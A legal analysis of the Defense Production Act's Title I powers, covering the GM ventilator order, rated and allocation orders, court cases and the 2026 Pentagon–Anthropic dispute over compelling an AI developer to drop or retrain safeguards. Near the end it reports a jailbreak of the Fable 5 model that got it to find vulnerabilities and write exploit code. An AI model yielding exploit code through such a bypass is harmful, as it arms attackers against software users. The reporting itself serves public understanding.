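On March 18, 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13909, finding that the medical resources needed against COVID-19, including ventilators and protective equipment, met the Act's test for controlling civilian supplies. He gave the Title I powers over these resources to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Two days later, General Motors (GM) began working with Ventec Life Systems, a ventilator maker near Seattle. Gardner Web's *GM Inks $490 Million Ventilator Contract Under Defense Production Act* notes that the two companies did so voluntarily.

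On March 27 Trump signed a memorandum telling the HHS secretary to use "any and all authority available under the Act" to make GM accept, perform and prioritize contracts for as many ventilators as the secretary thought appropriate (Fogel, *President Trump Signs Defense Production Act Memorandum Regarding General Motors*, 2020). Trump's stated reasons were a little contradictory. He called the negotiations with GM "productive" and complained in the next sentence that "GM was wasting time" (White House, *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production*, 2020). By then GM was within weeks of starting production, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump orders GM to make ventilators under Cold War-era act* (2020).

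The memorandum set no quantity, price or delivery date, so HHS and GM still had to agree on a contract, which took another 12 days. HHS agreed to pay $489.4 million for 30,000 ventilators for the national stockpile, or about $16,300 each. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported that a distributor had charged the Department of Veterans Affairs $16,800 for the same device a year earlier, and GM said it was producing at cost. CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020) reported that the contract called for 6,132 ventilators by June 1 and the rest by the end of August. GM finished the order around the end of August, on schedule.

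It is hard to say how much the compulsion added. GM had already indicated that it would mass-produce ventilators whether or not the government compelled it to, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *GM Will Build 30,000 Ventilators For U.S. Government* (2020). GM had also shut its North American car plants in March because of the pandemic, so the ventilators displaced few cars. The memorandum may have sped up the contract, but nobody can know how long the talks would have taken without it.

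The rating probably mattered more to GM's suppliers. A company that makes valves or circuit boards has other customers, and the rating put GM's orders ahead of theirs, so the most famous compulsory order of the pandemic mainly helped a willing company get parts.

HHS placed other rated orders that spring, including one for 50,000 ventilators from General Electric, which was working with Ford. By November 2020, GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) had identified 43 medical contracts and agreements, initially worth about $3.9 billion, that carried ratings or paid for extra production.

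### What a supplier can refuse

HHS has its own rules for health resources, but an order for AI would come under Commerce's. Under Commerce's rules, a rated order needs a priority rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" is not enough), an authorized signature, and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use. The rating consists of DO or DX, the higher of the two, followed by a symbol for the program. In DX-A2, for example, A2 marks a missile or space order. A supplier must put DO orders ahead of unrated ones and DX orders ahead of both, but it doesn't have to rearrange its schedule if it can already meet every delivery date.

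The supplier must accept or reject a DO order in writing within 15 working days, and a DX order within 10, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019). In an emergency, the buyer can demand an answer within six hours if a disaster has already struck, or within 12 if one is imminent.

The default is that the supplier must say yes. It cannot charge more than it would for a comparable private order or impose different terms, and a full order book of private customers is no excuse. If it cannot deliver by the requested date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. Beyond that, it may reject a rated order on five grounds, provided it does not discriminate among customers:

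- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the supplier does not supply, or a service it does not perform.
- The supplier makes, acquires or provides the item only for its own use, and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. (This ground does not work against the US government.)
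- Filling the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the DPA or related laws.

The first ground is relevant to the Pentagon's 2026 threat against the AI developer Anthropic, made during a dispute over the terms on which the company would supply its models.

The own-use ground is limited if a company has sold any of the item in the past two years. The company must then accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold or the same share of its production, whichever is greater. Suppose a chemical company makes a catalyst for its own plants, and over the past two years it sold 200 of the 2,000 kilograms it produced. If it makes 5,000 kilograms this year, it could have to supply a tenth of that, or 500 kilograms, even though it sold only 200.

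A developer that received a rated order for safety research would probably rely on the second and third grounds to refuse it. But Commerce can override both, because the list in its rules begins with the words "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The Act itself is broader than the rules. Section 101, in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require acceptance by "any person he finds to be capable of" performing the order. That is a much looser test than already having the product for sale. GM had never sold ventilators, but it could plainly build them with Ventec's help. GM did not refuse, so no court had to decide whether it could have.

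Section 101 has one firm exception, for "contracts of employment". The government can order a company to do a job, but it can't use Title I to stop the company's engineers from resigning to avoid the work.

The Pentagon also assigns ratings to some research and development contracts, using a box on the government's standard contract forms. But companies generally compete for those contracts, and the rating determines whose work comes first once a company has taken the job. There seems to be no public example of the government using a rating to make an unwilling company start a new line of research.

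Willfully breaking the rules carries the same maximum fine and prison term as refusing a section 705 survey, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

### Who loses their place in line

A supplier with a rated order generally has to put the same rating on the purchases it makes to fill that order. If a contractor receives a DO-A3 order for a navigation system and needs semiconductors to build it, it must use a DO-A3 rating to buy the chips, and the chip maker must do the same with its own suppliers. A single government order can therefore lead to many rated orders between private companies. The rules exempt small purchases, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) set the cut-off at $125,000, half the federal threshold for simplified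 purchasing at the time.

The effect on other customers was easier to see with vaccines than with ventilators. Agencies gave the main vaccine contracts priority ratings, so vaccine makers got filters, vials and factory time before other customers. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its treatment for a serious eye disease, because the factory that made it had to fill vaccine orders first. Delaying one drug to speed up vaccines during a pandemic was very likely right, but the people with the eye disease had no say in the decision.

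The government used the Act more broadly during the 2022 baby formula shortage, when it did not need to buy anything itself. After a recall at Abbott Nutrition's Michigan factory caused the national shortage, President Biden found that formula ingredients met the Act's test for controlling civilian supplies. HHS then let formula makers put ratings on their own orders for ingredients such as sugar and corn syrup. Section 101 allows this because it covers any contract the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense, including one between two private companies.

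Section 707 of the DPA shields suppliers from liability for acts that result even "indirectly" from complying with an order under the act, whether or not the order is valid. The displaced customer therefore usually bears the loss, and the supplier has a strong reason to comply before disputing the order.

### What courts have decided

The leading case on that loss is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). Eastern had ordered about a hundred jets, and many arrived late because the manufacturer and its suppliers gave priority to military work for the Vietnam War. A jury awarded Eastern about $25 million, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the award and ordered a new trial. Officials had often relied on informal requests instead of formal ratings, and the court held that a supplier could still have a defense if it complied with those requests without waiting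 for a formal rating.

The liability shield in Section 707 does not require the government to pay a company's legal bills. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two chemical companies asked the government to reimburse them for settling claims by veterans exposed to Agent Orange. The government had ordered the herbicide under the DPA and prescribed its specifications. The Supreme Court ruled against the companies, reasoning that Section 707 may give a company a defense but does not make the government cover the cost if the company ends up paying anyway. *Hercules* also shows that a DPA contract can specify a product in detail, including details that turn out to be dangerous.

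The meat plant cases involved a vaguer order. In April 2020, after outbreaks among workers had closed several large plants, Trump signed Executive Order 13917. He found that meat and poultry met the same test as medical supplies, and he told the Secretary of Agriculture to make sure that processors kept operating in line with federal health and workplace safety guidance. The Agriculture Department never sent a plant a rated order or an allocation order, although newspapers widely reported the executive order as an order to stay open.

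That omission mattered when workers and their families sued Tyson Foods in Texas, alleging that it had failed to protect employees from the virus. Tyson wanted the cases heard in federal court, under a law that covers companies acting at the direction of federal officials. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the cases back to state court because the government had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had never required it to. The Eighth Circuit had reached a similar result in a case about an Iowa plant.

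The same court considered whether a late supplier had an excuse in *Eastern* and which court should hear a negligence claim in *Glenn*, so the two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Neither of the Tyson rulings decided whether section 707 would defeat the workers' claims. Still, a company that wants the Act's protection would be wise to get a signed order addressed to it, because an executive order that tells a cabinet secretary to act may put a lot of pressure on the company while giving it little legal protection.

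Few reported cases involve a company that flatly refused a rated order, perhaps because most suppliers welcome them. Courts have therefore said much more about what happens after a company complies than about how far the government can go to compel a company that refuses.

In both the meat and formula cases, a health or safety problem had closed plants, and the president used Title I to keep supplies coming. The meat order referred to safety guidance, but its purpose was continued production. Using Title I to slow down or hold back a dangerous product would be the opposite of its usual use.

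### Allocation orders

Title I does contain a power to restrict production and sales, the allocation order. eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, describes three kinds:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet. A steel mill might have to keep a tenth of next quarter's output free.
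- A directive makes a company "take or refrain from taking certain actions". It can stop or reduce production of an item, prohibit the use of certain materials or facilities, or divert them from one purpose to another.
- An allotment sets the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility that may go to a specific use. During a copper shortage, for instance, builders might get a fixed tonnage for wiring.

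Commerce's own rules restrict its power to issue directives. The department may use allocation orders only when rated orders can't secure enough supply for national defense, or when relying on rated orders would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the ordinary economy. It must spread allocation orders equitably among suppliers and must not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. It must also prepare a plan that sets out the problem, the objective, the likely effect on civilians and the start and end dates. An order that singled out one company because its product was dangerous, with no shortage to solve, would fit these rules badly. Commerce could amend them, but the Act would still describe the power as one to "allocate materials, services, and facilities".

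Officials used allocation heavily during the Korean War to divide up steel, copper and aluminum, but it had largely fallen out of use by the end of the Cold War. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) revived it to hold back exports of masks and gloves. In 2025 a presidential proclamation authorized requirements that some copper be sold domestically.

The boldest recent example came in August 2026, when Commerce issued a directive covering tungsten scrap and black mass (shredded lithium-ion battery scrap). Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues (2026) explain in *BIS Imposes Critical Minerals Export Restrictions on Black Mass and Tungsten Waste* that American sellers must make all of their monthly sales to US persons unless Commerce grants an exception. The order took effect on August 27 for one year, although Commerce may extend it. Companies can ask for relief if, for example,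 they face exceptional hardship or want to send scrap abroad for refining and bring the refined material back. Commerce says it intends to answer these requests within 14 days. Customs officers can detain shipments that break the rule.

The directive shows that the government can use Title I to forbid sales, and can do so quickly. It took effect four weeks after the president's finding. The government withheld a scarce material from foreign buyers so that Americans would have more of it, which is still allocation in the ordinary sense. The directive therefore gives less support to an order that withholds a product from everyone.

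### When the president must make special findings

Section 101(b) requires the president to make two findings before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, one on scarcity and one on "appreciable hardship" in that market.

Summaries often stretch this limit. In its August 2026 overview of the reform bill, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the president may not use Title I powers at all without these findings. The statute's wording is narrower. It covers only efforts to control the "general distribution" of a "material" in the "civilian market". An army order for 500 trucks needs no finding of scarcity, and neither would a Pentagon order for access to one company's AI model. (Another official must still determine that the program promotes national defense, as Executive Order 13603 requires.)

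The limit dates from the end of the Korean War in 1953, when Congress kept the power to put defense production first but largely withdrew the power to manage civilian markets, except in serious shortages. In 1991 Congress added "services" to the things a president may allocate, but not to section 101(b). On the plain text, a president could perhaps control the general distribution of a service without making either finding. A court might resist that odd result, especially since the Act defines materials to include services ancillary to their use. But whether the president has to show that an AI model is scarce could depend on whether the model counts as a material or a service.

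Where the findings do apply, recent presidents have made them for a wide range of goods:

| Date | Material | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Medical resources for COVID-19 | Rated contracts and limits on exports |
| April 2020 | Meat and poultry | No rated or allocation orders |
| May 2022 | Ingredients for infant formula | Ratings on formula makers' purchases |
| July 2025 | Copper | Authority to require domestic sales |
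| July 2026 | Recoverable critical minerals | The directive on black mass and tungsten scrap |

The findings are short. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), which led to the scrap directive, mostly repeats the statute's wording and adds, without figures, that the country relies heavily on imports. The findings that section 101(b) requires are therefore easy to write, but they are harder to make honestly for a product that isn't scarce. Chips for AI have been in short supply, but companies can sell access to a finished model to as many customers as their computers can serve, and several companies offer similar models.

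### How the reform bill would change Title I

H.R. 7688, the pending reform bill, would add a third condition. The government would have to be using its powers to address a national emergency declared by the president, a natural disaster declared under the main federal disaster relief law, or a public health emergency determined by the HHS secretary.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) inserts the new test into section 101(b), so it would restrict only control of civilian distribution, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition on invoking Title I in general. The Pentagon could still place a rated order with a single company in ordinary times. Even where the test applied, it would not be very demanding, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own and keep dozens of them in force.

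Other changes may matter more. The bill would:

- delete "or appropriate" from the main power in section 101(a), so that an order would have to be "necessary" to promote the national defense
- limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a single possible extension of up to 180 days after a report to Congress
- raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000

One provision of the bill, however, might make it harder for an AI developer to refuse a rated order than it is now. The provision would let the agencies that run Title I "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies and critical minerals, and the president could designate frontier AI as a critical technology. The regulations that agencies could waive include those that let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply or makes only for its own use. Commerce can already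 direct a supplier to accept such an order, but the bill would give that override a basis in statute.

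## The Pentagon's threat to use the Act against Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to force Anthropic, a frontier developer, to supply its Claude models to the military without two restrictions on their use. The government never issued an order under the Act. Three days after the threat, it instead told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. No court has therefore decided whether Title I could have supported Hegseth's demand, but the dispute prompted the most detailed public analysis so far of what the government could require of an AI developer under that title.

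### The events of February 2026

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of two lawsuits over the dispute. By 2025 the military had its own versions, called Claude Gov, and that July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy, the contract terms listing what a customer may not do with the model, was looser for this work than for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own.

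In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this a general policy by signing a memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in every contract through which the department buys AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

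Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday, February 27, to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and from companies that worked with the military. Alternatively, he might invoke the DPA, declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to comply.

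Amodei refused publicly on Thursday, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. On Friday at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defense.

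These announcements still sought to compel some work from Anthropic. Hegseth declared that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out. Neither cited the DPA, although it is the obvious statute for forcing an unwilling supplier to keep delivering.

The formal designation followed on March 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei the next morning about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

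### What each side argued

Anthropic's objections were partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for its staff to read, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

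Hegseth and Michael saw the restrictions as a private company's claim to control lawful operations. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power" over the military's decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. His other example was that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, later questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use. Michael also worried that models are so hard to inspect that a developer that disapproved could build hidden limits into the next version.

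Thayer (2026) put the Pentagon's case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Thayer argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of AI that the military depends on.

Having to telephone a software company in the middle of a battle would be a real problem for a commander. But it is a much better reason to change suppliers than to force Anthropic to stay, particularly when Hegseth had just said he had many others to choose from. A DPA order would have had to rest on the claim that the national defense needed Claude in particular.

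### Faster access to the existing service

The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legality of an order would depend on what the government demanded. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in one of the lawsuits, but in his analysis of the Act he finds considerable merit in the government's position.

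The least controversial demand would be for faster access. A rated order could, for example, move Air Force analysts ahead of a bank and a game studio already waiting, without changing the service or its terms. Title I plainly allows this, and agencies already use priority ratings to buy software and IT services.

A rated order that accepted Anthropic's usual terms would not have helped Hegseth, because it would have left both restrictions in place. The Pentagon already had Claude, and its objection was to the terms.

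### The same service without the restrictions

Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon most likely wanted the same model under a different contract. The legal question is whether Claude without the usage policy is the same product on new terms or a different product.

The government can argue that Claude without the two restrictions is the same product, because the model's weights and abilities would stay the same and only a few lines of the contract would change. Facts that later came out in court support this view. For the military's work, the restrictions existed only in the contract, so removing them would have required no engineering. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

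Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells. It offers no version of Claude that customers may use for autonomous killing, just as an insurer that excludes war damage from every policy does not sell war insurance. It could also cite the Commerce Department's rules, which let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".

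That exception might not protect Anthropic. A government lawyer could argue that "terms of sale" covers only matters such as price, credit and delivery. Anthropic had also written a looser policy for the military, which makes its terms look negotiable rather than regular, although every version kept the two restrictions. Commerce can also override the exception.

The government could also try the allocation power. Section 101 lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense, and those conditions could include a ban on usage restrictions. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, another analyst of the Act, as writing that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk", but adds that the section's broad language arguably favors the government.

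The words are broad, but they describe how the president may divide up a service, and Commerce's own rules reserve allocation orders for serious supply problems. The Pentagon had no shortage of Claude, so Commerce would have had to stretch its rules or rewrite them before ordering one company to remove a contract clause through an allocation order. The government's better route was probably a rated order backed by a Commerce directive, which would have had a reasonable chance in court.

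### A model retrained to drop its safeguards

Removing the contract terms might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted, because Claude's training also limits what it will do. The federal appeals court in Washington later noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. To remove those restrictions, the government would have to order Anthropic to retrain the model.

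Retraining looks much more like an order for a product that Anthropic has never made or sold, and Commerce's rules let a supplier refuse such orders by default. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model the way a company updates ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers then have to test and approve.

There is an older dispute about whether the Act itself contains that limit. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security read Title I broadly and say the government can make a company accept a contract for a product it doesn't ordinarily make. The word "capable" in section 101 supports their reading. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, reads Title I more narrowly. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Baker argues that if Congress had meant to require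 such contracts, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine also supports the narrower reading.

The government has three further replies. The first, from Rozenshtein, is that the Act's definition of services includes the "development" of a critical technology item, and retraining a model is a kind of development. Second, Anthropic already makes tailored models for national security customers, so the company would struggle to argue that adapting Claude for the government is a service it does not perform. When a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Third, the government has already used the DPA to buy a product made to its own detailed specifications, Agent Orange.

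How new the product is could therefore depend on how much work the change takes. If a few days of extra training would stop Claude from refusing a certain kind of military request, the result would look like another version of Claude Gov. If Anthropic had to rebuild the model's training so that Claude could choose targets reliably, the government would be ordering a research project that might fail. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this, and putting a delivery date on a rated order would not give it the ability.

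Rozenshtein's closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, in one case by writing new software. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their own powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests because he thought Congress had chosen not to give the government the power it wanted. The government would be in a stronger position under the DPA, since Congress wrote it to compel production. But a judge might still hesitate to let officials order a company to build something that defeats the purpose of its own product.

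### Whether an order to retrain compels speech

Anthropic could also have argued under the First Amendment that a developer makes editorial choices when it trains a model, much as a newspaper does when it decides what to print. The developer chooses what the model will say, what it will refuse and how it will explain the refusal. Under this argument, an order to remove safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would make Anthropic express values it rejects.

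Supreme Court precedent gives some support to a First Amendment objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court recognized that a social media company can be engaging in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites with a message she disagreed with. A company forced to train a model to give answers the company finds abhorrent could argue that it is in the same position as the designer.

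But several justices in *Moody* questioned how far the principle extends to algorithms. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a company's free speech claim might be weaker if an AI system, rather than a person, made the decisions. A developer shapes its model's general behavior but does not choose each answer and often cannot predict it.

Much of the disputed behavior may not be speech. When a model steers a drone toward a target, it is working as part of a weapon, and it seems unimportant that it produces text along the way. Officials reading Claude's output on a classified system would also be unlikely to mistake it for Anthropic's opinion. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) when it upheld a law that pressed law schools to admit military recruiters, noting that students could tell the recruiters' views from the school's.

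The claim would probably fail against an order that only removed contract terms, because Anthropic would not have to say or create anything new. It would have a better chance against forced retraining, especially if the order covered how the model discusses moral questions in writing. It is hard to say how much better, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether training a model is expression.

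### How closely courts examined the security claim

The government chose the supply chain designation over the DPA, so the lawsuits tested other statutes. They still show how judges treat a national security claim against an American AI company. The Pentagon had relied on two laws that must be challenged in different courts, and the two courts reached opposite results.

In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but she compared its stated reason with what officials had said and done. The Pentagon first said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the military had deployed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. Lin also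 pointed to the DPA threat. If Anthropic was essential to national security on February 24, she reasoned, it was hard to believe that officials honestly saw it as a saboteur a few days later. She concluded that they had punished the company for criticizing them in public, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process.

Lin's point about the DPA is a strong objection to the theory that Anthropic might sabotage its models, but a weaker one to the more modest theory that Claude was valuable and its supplier unreliable. A government could sensibly believe both, and either force the supplier to deliver or find another. Lawfare, a legal publication, found serious legal problems with the designation but agreed that Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability.

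The appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to accept something close to that modest theory. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude's continued use, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). He found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on AI regulation. He thought weighing the competing risks was a job for the president and the secretary.

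The judges also disagreed about the meaning of the 2018 law behind this second designation. Its definition of a supply chain risk includes acts that "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that the definition does not require bad intent, and that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which quotes this passage, is a critical analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

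The California ruling was still in effect after the September decision, so Anthropic had won under one law and lost under the other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

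A company fighting a DPA order could expect similar disagreement. The Act allows orders that the president "deems necessary or appropriate", so few judges would want to decide whether the military needed a particular model. An argument about what the statute's words allow would be safer, though Anthropic lost one of those as well. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bullock expected a company in this position to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and ask a judge for an emergency order. If the judge refused, the company might have to supply the unrestricted model for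 months before it got a final ruling.

### Whether the same power could order safeguards in

People who want the government to require AI safeguards might find the wide reading of Title I attractive, but it would also let the president order safeguards removed. If the president can set the terms on which a developer supplies a model, he can insist on safety terms. If "development" covers retraining, he can have a model retrained to refuse more requests or fewer. Title I has no rule that favors caution, and the test is whether the order promotes national defense.

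For models the government buys for itself, this seems right. A future defense secretary who shared Amodei's worries could order a rival developer to supply a model that will not pick targets without human approval. The rival could object that it sold no such model, but the government could give the same answers it would have given Anthropic, and they should work against the rival if they would have worked against Anthropic.

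The two orders stop being equivalent when the safeguard is meant to protect the public, because in practice the Act makes it easier to remove safeguards from the military's copy of a model than to add them to the public's. Hegseth wanted to change the terms only for his own department, and other customers' versions of Claude would have stayed the same. Making every chatbot in the country refuse to help make nerve gas would require changing what developers sell to everyone else. The government is not the buyer in those sales, so an ordinary rated order would do little. The government would have to use an allocation order, and if a model counts as a material, the president might also have to find that it is scarce. Hegseth's demand needed no such finding.

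The government would also need different evidence to add a safeguard than to remove one. An official could justify removing a safeguard by pointing to a military task that the model had refused. To justify adding one, the official would need to show that the model could give real help to an attacker, perhaps with test results that the government had demanded under section 705. That case could be very strong for a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it would be harder to make for a danger that the official only expects in later models.

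If training is expression, a developer could raise a free speech claim against an order to add a safeguard or an order to remove one. But the government's reasons matter a great deal under the First Amendment, and they would differ between the two cases. Preventing mass casualties is a better reason to override a company's choices than getting standard contract language from one vendor when others have already agreed to it.

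So the facts could justify one order and not the other, even though both rely on the same power. How much protection that gives depends on whether judges examine the facts as closely as Lin did or leave the balance to the president, as the appeals court's majority did. If they leave it to the president, one president would be fairly free to require safeguards, and a successor would be fairly free to order them removed. The Act has one limit that clearly favors safety, section 104's restriction on compelled help with chemical or biological weapons. A developer could cite that section if officials ordered it to remove a model's safeguards against such help, but the Act has no similar protection for safeguards against surveillance or autonomous weapons.

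## June 2026: a voluntary review order and a compulsory export order

In June 2026 the Trump administration tried twice to control the most capable AI models, and neither attempt relied on the DPA. On June 2 the president signed an executive order inviting developers to show their strongest models to the government before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export-control law to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two models it had released that week. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the government let them return after the company strengthened a safeguard and made several promises. Together, the two steps suggest that the government could get safety work from developers without a new act of Congress by asking first and keeping a compulsory power in reserve for those who decline.

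### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409 grew out of worries about hacking. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In early May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI had also renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

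The White House scrapped a first version of the order later that month. The draft proposed a 90-day review, but accounts differ on whether it was compulsory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls the testing mandatory. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the draft, like the final order, described the framework as voluntary and ruled out licensing. The second account is probably right, since it compares the two texts. Some of the confusion may come from officials who had likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", since the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a new drug.

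The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a shorter review. They first had to develop a classified way to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

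The 30 days run before a developer releases a model to its partners, although many news reports describe them as running before public release. Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to banks and power companies on October 1, so that they can fix their own software, and to release it publicly on November 1. It asks the government over the summer whether the model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government the model on September 1.

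A developer cannot check for itself whether its model meets the threshold, as it could under the 2023 reporting duty, which used a published computing threshold. The new threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside the order. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security.

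The voluntary review order binds agencies, not developers. It opens with a general reference to the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws" and cites no statute that would let officials compel a company to take part. The 2023 order relied on section 705 of the DPA, but a developer that ignored the 2026 order would break no law. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to participate.

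The order also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This clause stops officials from reading a licensing power into that section, but it doesn't remove their powers under other laws, which a standard provision near the end of the order preserves. Commerce could therefore use export-control law ten days later without violating the order.

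### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable, the version for general use, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests). Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations doing defensive security work could use it.

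Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about what happened next and how much the finding mattered. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government hardened its defenses. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work.

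Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

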